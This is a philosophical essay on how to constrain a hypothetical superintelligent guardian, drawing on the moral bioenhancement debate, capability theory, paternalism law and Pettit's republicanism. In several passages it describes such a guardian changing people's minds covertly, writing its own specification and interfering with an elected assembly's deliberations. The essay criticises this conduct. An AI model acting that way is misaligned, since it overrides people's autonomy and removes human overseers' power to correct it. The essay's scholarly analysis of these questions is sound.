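The bioethicist John Harris had already objected to projects of this kind. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) took this to mean that the ability to do right is worth nothing without the freedom to do wrong. He thought autonomy and virtue both depend on that freedom, and he preferred to improve people's conduct through education, upbringing and better reasoning in general. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* argues, with some justification, that Harris is inconsistent about why the freedom matters.

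The two sides answered each other at length in 2016. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) borrowed an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to act. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, since you made the same decision for the same reasons. Harris had compared this situation to staying in a room without knowing that the door is locked, where you are plainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu replied that you still stay freely, because the lock played no part in your decision.

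Harris (2016) replied in *Moral Blindness* with examples of losses that people might never notice. In one, officials cancel your passport without telling you, and you happen never to travel. In another, the God Machine comes to dislike Italian and erases your ability to speak it while you sleep, and you die before you next try. In a third, a seriously ill person hoards painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, the machine swaps them for sugar pills, and the person dies without reaching for them. Harris thought it absurd to say that the people in these examples had lost nothing.

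Sen's definition of a capability supports Harris, since under it you lose the capability to travel on the day the officials cancel your passport. Frankfurt's mechanism concerns a different question, whether people deserve praise or blame for what they did. Ruth could deserve full credit for a peaceful life under the God Machine and still have lost the ability to live any other way. But Harris's examples involve abilities that people have good reason to value. The lists protect free movement and communication, while the painkiller case concerns harm that people do only to themselves. Someone whose licence to murder was cancelled would lose an ability in the same sense, but no list would require anyone to restore it.

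Harris also objected that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under the machine. Persson and Savulescu replied that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that nothing people might learn from torturing a child is worth the child's suffering. They quoted Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why people should come to know good and evil when the knowledge requires so much suffering. They also rejected a comparison with slavery, because the machine, like decent laws, leaves people nearly all their freedom. They admitted that the machine restricts people more than a law does, because people can break a law.

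Harris has the stronger argument about whether anyone could trust such a machine. He imagined it reasoning that beautiful sights and the pleasures of the flesh lead people into temptation, and then engineering all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Persson and Savulescu had answered the worry that the machine might malfunction by comparing it with the Christian God, who permits atrocities and might be no more reliable. That comparison may trouble a believer, but it doesn't give a drafter any reason to trust a computer.

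In their last reply, *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) granted that the God Machine undermines freedom and is not moral enhancement, but they still think preventing murder is worth the loss of freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who supports such trades because he thinks moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. Whether such trades are justified then depends on how much the freedom to do evil is worth.

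### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher, values this freedom highly. His example is Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, who robs, beats and rapes until the state cures him. Doctors inject him with a drug that makes him ill while he watches violent films, and afterwards the thought of violence makes him too sick to act on it. The public is safer, but the prison chaplain worries that Alex can no longer choose. Hauskeller thinks the chaplain is right and that Alex has lost something important, the freedom to do evil. He admits that it sounds odd to prefer a world in which people can do evil, and some do, to a world in which nobody can, but he defends that preference.

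Alex is a poor test of Hauskeller's argument because he loses so much besides the ability to do evil. The films had music in them, so the music he loves now makes him sick too. He also cannot fight back when some of his former victims attack him, and later two policemen. Nussbaum's list covers both losses, the first under pleasurable experiences and the second under safety from assault, and they could account for much of a reader's unease. A man whose mind the God Machine had changed would still enjoy his music. Hauskeller's argument works only if readers would still be uneasy when the ability to do evil is the only thing missing, and it is hard to be sure that they would.

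John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, replied that moral freedom is an "axiological catalyst", something that changes the value of other things but has no value of its own. A gift is morally better if the giver could have kept the money, and a cruel act is worse if the person could have refrained. He also doubts that moral enhancement would have to take this freedom away.

Danaher's view fits the distinction that capability theorists draw between fasting and starving. The drafter can also use it to ask which good things would be worth less if nobody could commit murder. Generosity, loyalty and forgiveness would keep their value, since people could still be mean, faithless and bitter, but the restraint of someone who badly wants to kill would lose its value. That restraint is an achievement, but few people ever need it, and others bear the risk that it will fail.

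A guardian that also prevented lies and unkindness would do far more damage, because honesty and kindness would then be compulsory. Persson and Savulescu would allow small wrongs for a different reason. They think interference is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil. Unlike Danaher's reason, theirs grows weaker as the interference becomes gentler, and a superintelligence could make it very gentle.

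### Who decides what counts as moral

All this assumes that the machine knows what evil is. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, points out that any real programme of moral enhancement would have to take sides on contested questions, such as how much altruism matters compared with justice. A state that ran one would impose the majority's morality on everyone else, or perhaps even a minority's, since the project assumes that ordinary people are morally deficient. Dictators have always claimed that only they are fit to rule, and a bogus science of moral enhancement would let them claim scientific proof. Sparrow expects that drugs to make people docile would be easier to develop than drugs to make them good. He also thinks that a country with institutions strong enough to prevent such abuse would probably not need the drugs.

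The critics had also asked who would review the machine's decisions. Persson and Savulescu suggested an elected assembly, which could move borderline acts between a black list and a white list as experience required. A few entries would be permanent. The machine would always prevent the killing and torture of "innocent and non-consenting people", and would always allow certain other acts, which they do not specify.

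A short list of prohibited injuries would resolve much of Sparrow's objection. People who cannot agree about altruism and justice mostly agree about murder, so a drafter can tell the guardian to prevent the listed injuries without mentioning morality. Someone must still write the specification, and it should not be the guardian, which wrote its own in the 2012 story.

The permanent entries are enforced in an alarming way. If members of the assembly were about to reclassify one, the guardian would interfere with the decision, presumably by changing their minds, as it does a murderer's. But no one is tortured when the assembly votes to permit torture, and the guardian could refuse to act on the result. Tampering with the members' deliberations would breach the political half of Nussbaum's tenth item for everyone they represent, to prevent something the guardian could prevent anyway.

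### One assault, four interventions

Suppose the man with the knife, Owen, decided on Saturday to attack Ruth on Monday night, and the guardian learned of his decision the same day. It could warn Ruth, catch Owen's arm on Monday, change his intention, or lock him up over the weekend.

| Intervention | What Owen loses | What other people lose | If Owen would have changed his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
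| Warning Ruth | Some of his standing with other people, if she tells them | Ruth's free movement and freedom from fear | Ruth hides from nobody |
| Blocking the blow | Free movement, for a few minutes | Little, though Ruth may see the knife | No blow comes, and the robot has nothing to block |
| Changing the intention | Practical reason | Confidence that their decisions are their own | Nobody finds out |
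| Detaining Owen beforehand | Free movement, work, family life, play and politics | His family's life with him | Nobody can show it |

Warning Ruth restricts Owen the least, but it puts the burden of his plan on her. If she stays indoors on Monday, she is like the woman who lives near a polling station but is afraid to walk to it. The guardian should probably warn her anyway, so that she can decide for herself whether to go out. But the warning doesn't count as protection unless something else keeps her safe when she goes out.

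Blocking the blow affects almost nothing on Owen's side of the list. Sparrow observes that a sedative gas can stop an assault, but that nobody would call it moral enhancement. For Sparrow, an enhancement must improve at least the attacker's motives. Leaving those motives alone is an advantage for a guardian. Owen still hates Ruth on Tuesday, which is a reason to watch him and perhaps to put him on trial, but his character remains his own to work on.

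A late block also preserves most of what Harris wanted. Owen can stand outside her building on Monday night, think about what he is going to do, and put the knife away, and he gets the credit if he does. He remains free to choose to fall, as Savulescu and Persson put it in a footnote, though he cannot act on that choice.

Changing Owen's intention on Saturday would spare Ruth all danger, and he might never know. But it would harm his practical reason, even though stabbing Ruth is no part of a conception of the good, because it would interfere with the faculty he uses for all his plans. His new decision wouldn't come from any reason he had considered, and he would have a false belief about its source. When he later reflected on what kind of man he is, he would rely on that false belief.

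The machine also could not easily change only one intention. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the idea is intelligible, because intentions depend on beliefs and desires. If Owen still hates Ruth and still expects to get away with it, he will presumably form the same plan again on Sunday. To prevent that, the machine must either keep deleting the plan or also change his hatred and his expectation.

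Ruth suffers too, because the computer changes minds without telling anyone and nobody knows how often. If she thinks of leaving her job and then decides against it, she cannot be certain that the second thought was hers. An official assurance that the computer alters only murderers would not remove her doubt, because a mind it had altered would find the assurance convincing. Everyone in the city lives with this doubt so that a few people can be stopped without noticing. The 2012 version also requires doctors to modify every embryo's neurons, which raises a question of bodily integrity for people who will never plan a crime.

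Open persuasion is different. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to explain why moral education respects its pupil and brain manipulation does not, even if both leave the brain in exactly the same state. A teacher must be ready to justify what she teaches and may lose the argument, whereas someone who adjusts a person's brain treats that person as an object. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017) describes a gentler machine, an AI that would help people make better moral decisions. A guardian could ring Owen on Saturday, say who is calling, and argue with him. A superintelligence might be too persuasive for the argument to be fair, so the drafter should require it to use only honest reasons that Owen can check. It does not need to win the argument, because a robot will be ready on Monday.

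Detention affects almost every capability on Nussbaum's list. Prison already does this, but normally after a trial and for something the prisoner did. Savulescu and Persson compare the God Machine to a life sentence, and it seems humane by that comparison. But neither seems necessary if a robot can prevent the violence by holding a man's arm for a few minutes.

A guardian that waited until the last moment would be too late to stop some attacks. Harris quotes an early paper in which Persson and Savulescu worried that someone might engineer a strain of smallpox able to kill most of humanity. The guardian would have to act earlier, but it could withhold the materials or seal the laboratory before detaining anyone. Detention would be defensible only if those measures were not enough and the person had taken steps that no innocent purpose could explain, and only until a human court could hear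 the case.

### False predictions and self-defence

In the 2012 version of the God Machine, the machine waits until a murder has become inevitable, but in the 2016 version it may step in earlier, when someone is only about to decide. Many people who plan violence change their minds within days, so the earlier the machine steps in, the more people it will stop who would have stopped themselves.

Such mistakes are much easier to discover with some methods than with others. If the robot grabs a man who was only reaching for his keys, he and any bystanders know it made a mistake, and he can complain. If it holds him in a cell for the weekend, the weekend passes without an assault whether or not he was dangerous. If it changes his mind, there is even less evidence, because he will say that he decided against violence himself. A guardian that detained or altered people could therefore repeat the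 same mistake for decades and appear to have a perfect record. Of these methods, only waiting until the last safe moment tests the prediction. How many wrongful restraints a city should accept for each assault prevented is a separate question about where to set thresholds.

The guardian must also be able to recognise self-defence. Suppose Ruth gets the knife before the robot arrives and is about to use it on Owen. A machine that looked only at intentions couldn't tell them apart, because each meant to stab the other. The black list protects the innocent, so it allows Ruth to defend herself, but the guardian has to know who attacked whom and whether the danger is over. If Ruth strikes Owen again once he is on the ground and the robot is holding him, that is revenge rather than self-defence.

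No list includes self-defence as a capability. It matters as a means to one that Nussbaum does include, safety from assault, and people need it less when somebody else reliably keeps them safe. The guardian may therefore restrain Ruth only once it has made her safe. The need for self-defence is also another reason not to alter people's minds. Alex could not defend himself when others attacked him, and people whom the guardian had made incapable of violence would be just as helpless whenever it was slow or broken. A robot that physically restrains attackers leaves everyone able to defend themselves when it is absent.

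### Rebellion and consensual fights

Harris quotes Cassius's boast in *Julius Caesar* that he can always escape tyranny by killing himself. Cassius instead helped kill Caesar. Whether a God Machine would have stopped him depends on whether it classified Caesar as innocent, and reasonable people have disagreed about his innocence for two thousand years.

The rule in the 2012 story gives a worse result. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. A machine that prevented whatever the law punished with prison would have changed the officers' minds and left alone the officials who were murdering people on the state's orders. The 2016 black list does better because it protects innocent people from officials as well as criminals. If a machine using that list had stopped every guard and executioner, the officers would have had far less reason to plant a bomb.

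That is the best reply to the worry about rebellion, but it depends on the guardian restraining the police and the army exactly as it restrains everyone else, and a drafter should insist on this condition. The reply also covers only tyrants who kill and torture. A government can rule by taking away jobs, passports and newspapers, which may never reach the guardian's threshold for intervening, while any violent attempt to remove that government would. The white list that Persson and Savulescu left blank should therefore permanently include nonviolent resistance: strikes, protests, refusing orders, leaving the country, and organising all of these in private.

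Nonviolent methods such as strikes might not be enough if the tyrant were the guardian or someone who controlled it. A strike works by withholding what the ruler needs, and a system with its own factories and robots may not need anyone's labour. An armed rising would also have little chance against a system that could disarm a nuclear power. Leaving people able to fight would therefore give them little protection, so the drafter has to give them some other power over the guardian, which depends on who keeps final authority.

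Boxing is a simpler case. Two boxers who try to knock each other out have both agreed to what would be assault in the street. The black list exempts them because it covers only people who do not consent, and the entry for play on Nussbaum's list gives them some support. A rule that followed the criminal law would be less predictable. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic sex, although boxing remained lawful. Under such a rule, the guardian would have had to leave the boxers alone and stop the other men, for reasons that have little to do with how badly anyone was hurt.

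Consent is the better test, but the guardian has to check that it is real and that it lasts. A fighter whose manager has threatened his family has not consented, and one who can no longer lift his gloves may be unable to say that he wants to stop. In both cases the guardian can end the bout, as a referee would. But if a fighter is clear-headed, knows what another round may do to his brain and still wants to continue, a rule against violence to others does not justify stopping him.

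## Deciding which mistakes people must stay free to make

A boxer who wants another round is risking only his own brain. People who marry badly, refuse an operation or put their savings into a friend's restaurant take similar risks. A guardian that stopped them would be acting paternalistically, because it would be interfering without their consent for their own good rather than to protect others.

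### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This does not really infringe the man's liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which is interference with choices that people make in ignorance, under pressure or without the mental abilities needed. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, stopping him would be hard paternalism, which overrides informed and voluntary choices.

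The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that soft paternalism was not really paternalism. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, accepts this for a man stopped from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, who will stop being annoyed as soon as he hears the explanation. But a patient with dementia whose carers won't let her cook or spend her own money may never accept their explanation, even if it justifies what they do.

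Soft paternalism looks modest, which makes it dangerous when a guardian applies it. Everyone is ignorant of something that a superintelligence knows. Ruth does not know that the restaurant will close, and if she did, she would probably keep her flat. The guardian could therefore describe her transfer as a step onto a broken bridge, and it could describe almost any serious mistake the same way.

Mill's bridge example does not justify blocking Ruth. The passer-by grabs the man only because there is no time to warn him. A guardian that foresees the collapse a week ahead can put up a sign, so better foresight usually gives it less excuse for using force. The man is also wrong about a plain fact, whereas Ruth knows that new restaurants often fail and disagrees with the guardian only about this one. Once the guardian has told her its forecast and reasons, blocking her is hard paternalism.

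In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends hard paternalism. Drawing on behavioural economics and social psychology, she argues that people often reason so badly that they defeat their own goals, and that governments would often serve those goals better by stopping them. A common reply is that officials make mistakes too, and know less about a person's life than she does. That reply grows weaker as the guardian's forecasts improve, and it would fail against a guardian that was nearly always right. Hard paternalism would then allow it to block almost every serious error. Anyone who wants to protect Ruth's choice therefore needs a reason that holds even when she is wrong.

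### What mistakes are good for

People learn from their mistakes. Mill compared the mind to a muscle that grows only with use. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), by the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, recalls Aristotle's related observation that people develop traits by first acting in the relevant way. Ruth will probably judge business plans better after she has lost money on one. Her neighbours will also learn from her loss, as will anyone who wants to check the guardian's forecasts.

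A guardian could teach some of these lessons without the losses. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and Ruth could run an imaginary restaurant for a year in one afternoon. But a simulation could not show her whether she would stand by a friend when that required a real sacrifice. Even so, learning cannot justify every freedom to err. When a mistake is fatal, the person it kills cannot learn from it. And if learning were the only justification, a woman of ninety who has never learned anything from losing money would have no claim to remain free to lose it. The argument strongly supports the freedom to make small, recoverable mistakes, but offers much less support for the freedom to make large ones.

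A better reason to leave people free to make large mistakes is that the decision belongs to the person whose life it is. Den Hartogh calls authority "content-independent". When a patient has the right to decide, her decision counts whatever it is, just as drivers must keep to whichever side of the road the government chooses. If Ruth's decisions counted only when they were correct, she would have no authority, since people would go along with a correct decision anyway. Den Hartogh also thinks that people can treat each other as equals only if they presume each other competent. In 1972 Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, wrote that overprotection takes away the "dignity of risk".

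### When one adult may decide for another

Courts already have to decide when someone may lose this authority. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult lacks the capacity to make a decision only if she cannot make it because of an impairment or disturbance in the working of her mind or brain. To make the decision, she must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice.

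The assessor must presume that a person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding otherwise. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to choose her meals but unable to manage an inheritance. If she lacks capacity for a decision, others make it in her best interests, taking her wishes and values into account.

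Older laws often treated competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses the standard term of its time, argues that limited guardianship gives people more freedom while keeping the protection they need.

English judges had protected unwise decisions before the Act. In 1993 a patient at Broadmoor secure hospital, known as C, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that he had enjoyed a great career in medicine. A surgeon had put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 per cent. The High Court found that C could nevertheless understand and weigh the information about his foot. It upheld his refusal, and he survived.

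A guardian could follow the wording of the English test and still take over most people's decisions. The test requires a person to understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option, and a superintelligence could foresee thousands. If Ruth had to understand them all, she would lack capacity for even small decisions, such as buying a sandwich. English judges require people to grasp only the salient details, and a drafter should set the same standard.

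The requirement to weigh information is also easy to abuse, because a guardian that finds its own argument decisive may conclude that anyone who rejects it has failed to weigh it. Den Hartogh notes that doctors tend to investigate the competence of patients who refuse treatment and presume it in those who agree. He defends the practice because doctors would otherwise have to examine everybody. But a guardian has advice about everything, so the same practice would lead it to assess everyone who disagreed with it. A drafter should therefore require some sign of confusion other than disagreement before an assessment begins.

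### Support in place of substitution

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further than the English Act. Article 12 requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty distinguished legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and make decisions the law recognises, from mental capacity, which varies from person to person. It concluded that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity.

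The committee called on states to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making, in which helpers may explain the options and interpret what a person is trying to express, but she decides. If nobody can discover what she wants after serious efforts, the helpers should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than what they think is in her best interests. The committee also insisted that people may refuse support and have a right to take risks and make mistakes.

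Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that this interpretation could undermine disabled people's own rights to health, liberty and even life. Someone in a manic episode may give away her savings and be horrified a month later. If helpers follow her wishes during the episode, they override the ones she has held for years, and the phrase "will and preferences" does not specify which should count. For a person in a coma, the best interpretation of her will looks much like a substituted decision. Supporters can also manipulate the people they support, which is harder to detect than an order signed by a guardian. A superintelligent supporter would make that problem much worse.

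Nussbaum takes a position between the two and accepts surrogates for people with severe cognitive disabilities. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she admires the Swedish system, in which the preferred helper is a mentor who acts with the person's consent and leaves their civil rights intact. A court appoints an administrator with power to decide for the person only when a mentor is not enough. For some people who cannot choose even with help, Nussbaum would let a guardian aim at functionings, such as actual good health.

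English law requires an impairment of the mind or brain before someone can be found unable to make a decision. Critics say this discriminates against disabled people, but without it a guardian could judge anyone incapable by comparing them with itself. The earlier rule that a surrogate may act only when someone cannot make a choice at all, even with support, avoids both problems because it requires no diagnosis or comparison. The rule should also let a surrogate act for people who are too confused to know what they are choosing, but only while the confusion lasts.

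### Wikler's problem

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks why people of average intelligence may restrict the liberties of people with mild intellectual disabilities. If the reason is that they are more intelligent, then a gifted minority could claim the same power over people of average intelligence, and a superintelligence could claim it over everyone.

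Wikler considered the reply that competence depends on meeting a threshold, not on how one ranks against others. Someone who can count her change does not become more competent at the till by learning calculus. On this view, if ordinary adults have enough intelligence for the decisions in their lives, a being's greater intelligence gives it no claim to authority over them.

Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, objects that a threshold needs a justification, because adults who insist on their own may have set it just low enough to include themselves. She suggests looking for the abilities that separate making a bad choice from making no meaningful choice at all. Consciousness and language are her obvious candidates, and she adds that hallucinations or a gross mistake about the facts can also stop an action from expressing a person's will. This kind of threshold would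 still apply once a superintelligence exists, because Ruth's decision to sell her flat is a choice even if the guardian would have chosen much better.

*The Tacit Concept of Competence in J. S. Mill's On Liberty* interprets Mill as making competence depend on sensitivity to rational argument. This threshold would not protect people's freedom to make mistakes, because a guardian could classify anyone it failed to persuade as insensitive to argument.

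Doctors often require more competence from a patient when more is at stake. Mark Wicclair objected that this can make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh agrees that the authority to accept and the authority to refuse should go together, but thinks the risks may still affect how much competence the whole choice requires. He would openly weigh the harm to the patient, her values, her abilities and the cost of overriding her, and he rejects both a fixed threshold and any sharp line between soft and hard paternalism. That may be an honest account of good medical practice, but it is unsafe for a guardian, because a system that detects more risks than anyone else could keep raising the standard until nobody met it.

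Wikler himself found a deeper difficulty, which is that how much intelligence people need depends on how hard their society makes their lives. Someone who managed well on a farm may struggle in a modern city. So the majority partly decides who counts as incompetent when it designs its contracts, forms and jobs. A simpler society would give more people full liberty but deprive the majority of some benefits of complexity, and Wikler treated the choice between a simpler and a more complex society as a question of justice. He later returned to the problem in a book on human enhancement. Bostrom and Savulescu report in *Human Enhancement Ethics* that he gave a "tentative yes" to the suggestion that a cognitively superior population might have a duty to treat everyone else paternalistically.

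A guardian could easily raise the difficulty. Suppose it redesigned the property market so that every sale depended on forty linked contracts. Prices might fall, but Ruth might be unable to sell a flat without the guardian's help. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a similar possibility, in which vastly enhanced beings introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary people to take part in. The enhanced beings could defend this exclusion by pointing out that modern democracies already exclude children and some disabled adults.

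The threshold therefore protects people only if the guardian cannot move them below it. A drafter should forbid the guardian from treating someone as incompetent because of complexity it introduced, and require it to keep a workable route for people who want to act without it. Ruth could accept the forty contracts for the lower price, but she could also sell her flat with a short contract that she and a human lawyer understand. Keeping that freedom will sometimes mean paying more for the simple route.

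### Whether capability theories are paternalist

Capability theorists may be poorly placed to write such rules if their own theories are paternalist. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) finds that they move between three accounts of how functionings relate to capabilities, none of them entirely free of paternalism. He traces this to a tension between their opposition to paternalism, which favours capabilities, and their opposition to what Sen called fetishism, which favours functionings because an unused opportunity to eat, like an unused good, does nothing for a hungry person.

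Capability theorists usually reply that they promote capabilities as a rule and functionings only as an exception. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) examined Nussbaum's exceptions and derived five categories in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings. Compulsory schooling is a familiar example, and few people object to it for children. But there are so many exceptions that a drafter cannot rule out paternalism just by using the word "capability".

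In a different defence of this freedom, Serena Olsaretti argues that people are unlikely to endorse well-being that others have forced on them. If endorsement is part of a good life, forcing well-being on them is self-defeating. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* builds on this to argue that there is a reason to protect people's freedom to "dysfunction", for example by eating badly. But this defence depends on how people react to force, and a guardian that could shape their preferences might get them to endorse the result afterwards.

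Carter's own solution is to give freedom a "non-specific" value, separate from the value of any particular option. Ruth then loses something whenever the guardian removes an option, even a bad one. This is hard to reconcile with Sen's malaria example, in which people lose an option but are no less free in any way that matters. A drafter can still use the list to specify what the guardian must provide, and Carter's value to give it a reason to hesitate before taking anything away. The guardian doesn't have to supply Ruth with an unprofitable restaurant, but it needs a good reason to keep her out of one she has found.

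### London and Heidari's conditions

London and Heidari turn the capability approach into a formal test of whether an AI system benefits the people it affects. The set *Q* contains every combination of functionings that a person can achieve with her resources and abilities in her society. Its subset *Q\** contains the combinations that keep her at or above the minimum level of every central capability. A function *v* gives each combination a separate score for each of her own life goals. A combination belongs to *M*, her set of "maximal" lives, if no other achievable combination is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

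An interaction is permissible only if it passes two tests. With a prime marking what remains afterwards, they are:

- *Q\*′* ≠ ∅, meaning that she can still live above every minimum.
- For every *b* in *M* there is some *b′* in *Q′* with *v(b′)* ≥ *v(b)* on every goal, meaning that for each of her best lives she keeps one at least as good by her own values.

Suppose Ruth cares about security and about loyalty to her friend, and scores each out of ten, using invented numbers. Keeping the flat gives her 8 for security and 3 for loyalty. Investing in the restaurant, even though it fails, gives her 3 for security and 8 for loyalty. Neither life is better on both goals, so both belong to *M*. Now suppose the guardian blocks the sale but lets her lend her friend a small sum, which gives her 7 for security and 6 for loyalty. She has lost a life with 8 for loyalty and received nothing equal to it.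 Assuming she would remain above every minimum, the block passes the first test but fails the second.

The result depends entirely on *v*. If the guardian scored Ruth's options on security alone, the investment would no longer be in *M* and the block would pass both tests. London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from passing desires, and describe a momentous choice that follows a desire conflicting with those values as a breakdown in agency. A guardian could use that distinction to dismiss any choice it disliked, so the drafter should let Ruth say what her values are.

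London and Heidari limit the model behind these tests to competent adults at the moment of an interaction. The model treats a person's values as fixed and leaves aside how her abilities develop over her life, so it does not account for what Ruth might learn from losing the flat. They also say they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with it. But they count changes to a person's social conditions as interactions, so a guardian that made the property market too complex for Ruth would have to pass both tests.

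An interaction can pass these tests without being useful. A speaker that plays music on command gives most people only a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's access to the central capabilities or advances their own life plan. For example, an AI system might help a woman with early cognitive decline plan her meals and keep cooking.

London and Heidari would sometimes allow paternalism. In an example they adapt from Goldman, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. They think this is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly, the man doesn't know a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is a smaller burden to him than taking the wrong train. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate.

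The guardian had plenty of time to tell Ruth about the restaurant, so its block was unjustified. The conditions are less clear when someone hears the truth and does not believe it. Godwin imagines a man who refuses to accept that his diet could give him diabetes, whatever evidence an official shows him. If disbelief counts as ignorance, then anyone who disagrees with the guardian counts as ignorant. A drafter should treat people as informed once they have been given an honest explanation in terms they can check.

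London and Heidari are more comfortable with restrictions that people ask for. Someone who expects to get drunk can install software that stops him from sending messages he would regret, and an older woman can ask a system to disconnect scam calls. The drinker's arrangement is permissible because he starts it himself to prevent something he can foresee, and because it is limited in time and scope.

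A guardian may therefore pause a serious choice for long enough to check that the person knows the main facts and that nobody is forcing her. It must tell her what it foresees and then let her decide. It may enforce limits she has set for herself. It may decide for her only while she cannot choose even with support, and it must then follow her values as far as anyone can discover them.

### A marriage, a foot and a drug

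Suppose Ruth wants to marry Martin, and the guardian expects them to divorce bitterly within three years. It should check that Martin is not already married and that her family has not threatened her. If she wants to hear, it can also tell her what it thinks of her chances, without revealing everything it knows about Martin's private life. Then it must let her marry him. If it expects him to be violent, the rules on harm to others apply and it should keep her safe from him.

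English law supports this result. The Mental Capacity Act does not allow anyone to consent to marriage on another adult's behalf. In *Sheffield City Council v E* (2004), the judge held that a court should ask whether a woman understands what marriage is, not whether she is wise to marry a particular man. Godwin, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, notes that parenthood can change what people value, and marriage may do the same for Ruth. A forecast that she will regret the wedding may then describe how she will judge it after her priorities have changed. The guardian can help most by making sure she has her own money and somewhere to live if she wants to leave.

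Refusing treatment is a harder case because a mistake may be fatal. Godwin describes a patient of 42 with an infected foot. His chance of survival is 50 per cent with antibiotics alone and 99 per cent with an amputation. He understands both figures and would rather risk death than lose the foot. By the doctor's assessment he does not know best, so his right to refuse has to rest on his authority over his own body, which does not depend on the odds.

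The guardian should explain the figures again in another way, find out whether he is afraid of something it could fix, and offer to introduce him to people who live well with a prosthetic foot. If he still refuses, it must give him the antibiotics. It must also respect his refusal if he loses consciousness, provided he made clear beforehand that the refusal should still apply. If a hundred such patients refused, about fifty would die under this rule, and amputation would have saved all but one of them.

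Godwin's other patient is a twelve-year-old who understands the figures equally well and makes the same choice. Godwin thinks the usual explanation, that children lack capacity, cannot show why the doctor may override only the child. A guardian should not treat age as proof of competence or incompetence, but most societies will want parents and courts to have a say in the child's decision that they would not have in an adult's.

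An irreversible addiction raises a different problem for the rules, because the choice destroys the ability to choose. Suppose Ruth asks for a drug that gives great pleasure, knowing that one dose leaves almost everyone unable to want anything else for the rest of their lives. Mill opposed paternalism but would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since they would be using their freedom to give up all their future freedom. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* builds on that exception to allow interference that preserves a wider range of freedom for the person herself.

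The exception could end up overriding the rule, since a fatal refusal of treatment also ends all future choices. But surgeons could save the man with the infected foot only by cutting off part of his body against his will, while the guardian can prevent Ruth's addiction by declining to make or deliver one substance. Ruth would also live on after the dose with desires that she would now disown. A drafter could reasonably allow hard paternalism here, but only where the loss of choice is permanent and nearly certain, and where the guardian can prevent it by withholding the means without touching the person. A human institution should decide which substances qualify, because a guardian that made its own list might extend it to ordinary activities such as gambling, dating and eating out.

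Hardly any existing drug would meet that standard. Many people eventually stop using tobacco, alcohol and heroin, so a guardian should let adults take those risks and should make help easy to get. Godwin describes a man who agrees that he should give up sugar but cannot resist it, and an official who could order shops not to serve him. The order supports the man's own decision if he asks for it, but it is paternalism if he doesn't, even though he agrees with the official about sugar. Similarly, the guardian can offer to lock the cabinet of a drinker who wants to stop, and the drinker can decide while sober how long it stays locked and who else should hold a key.

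## Deciding who keeps the last word

Suppose the guardian keeps all these rules. It tells Ruth that it expects the restaurant to close, waits a day, and lets her money go through. It catches Owen's arm but leaves his mind alone. Ruth can do everything on Nussbaum's list, but only because the guardian allows it, and nobody in the city could stop the guardian from changing its policy tomorrow.

### The kindly master

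In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him go where he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is still unfree, so freedom must mean more than not being interfered with. Because the master could interfere whenever he felt like it, the slave has to study his moods, flatter him and keep out of his way. Pettit uses the word "domination" for being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does.

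Pettit connected the idea to capabilities in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). He took Sen's definition of a capability to mean that a person's own preference must decide the outcome, whichever option she prefers. On this reading, a woman who may invest only where her guardian would have invested does not have the capability to invest. Pettit added that this must hold whether or not other people are well disposed towards her, because otherwise she has only a favour that they can withdraw. He offered this as a defence of Sen, whose theory he thought already opposed domination.

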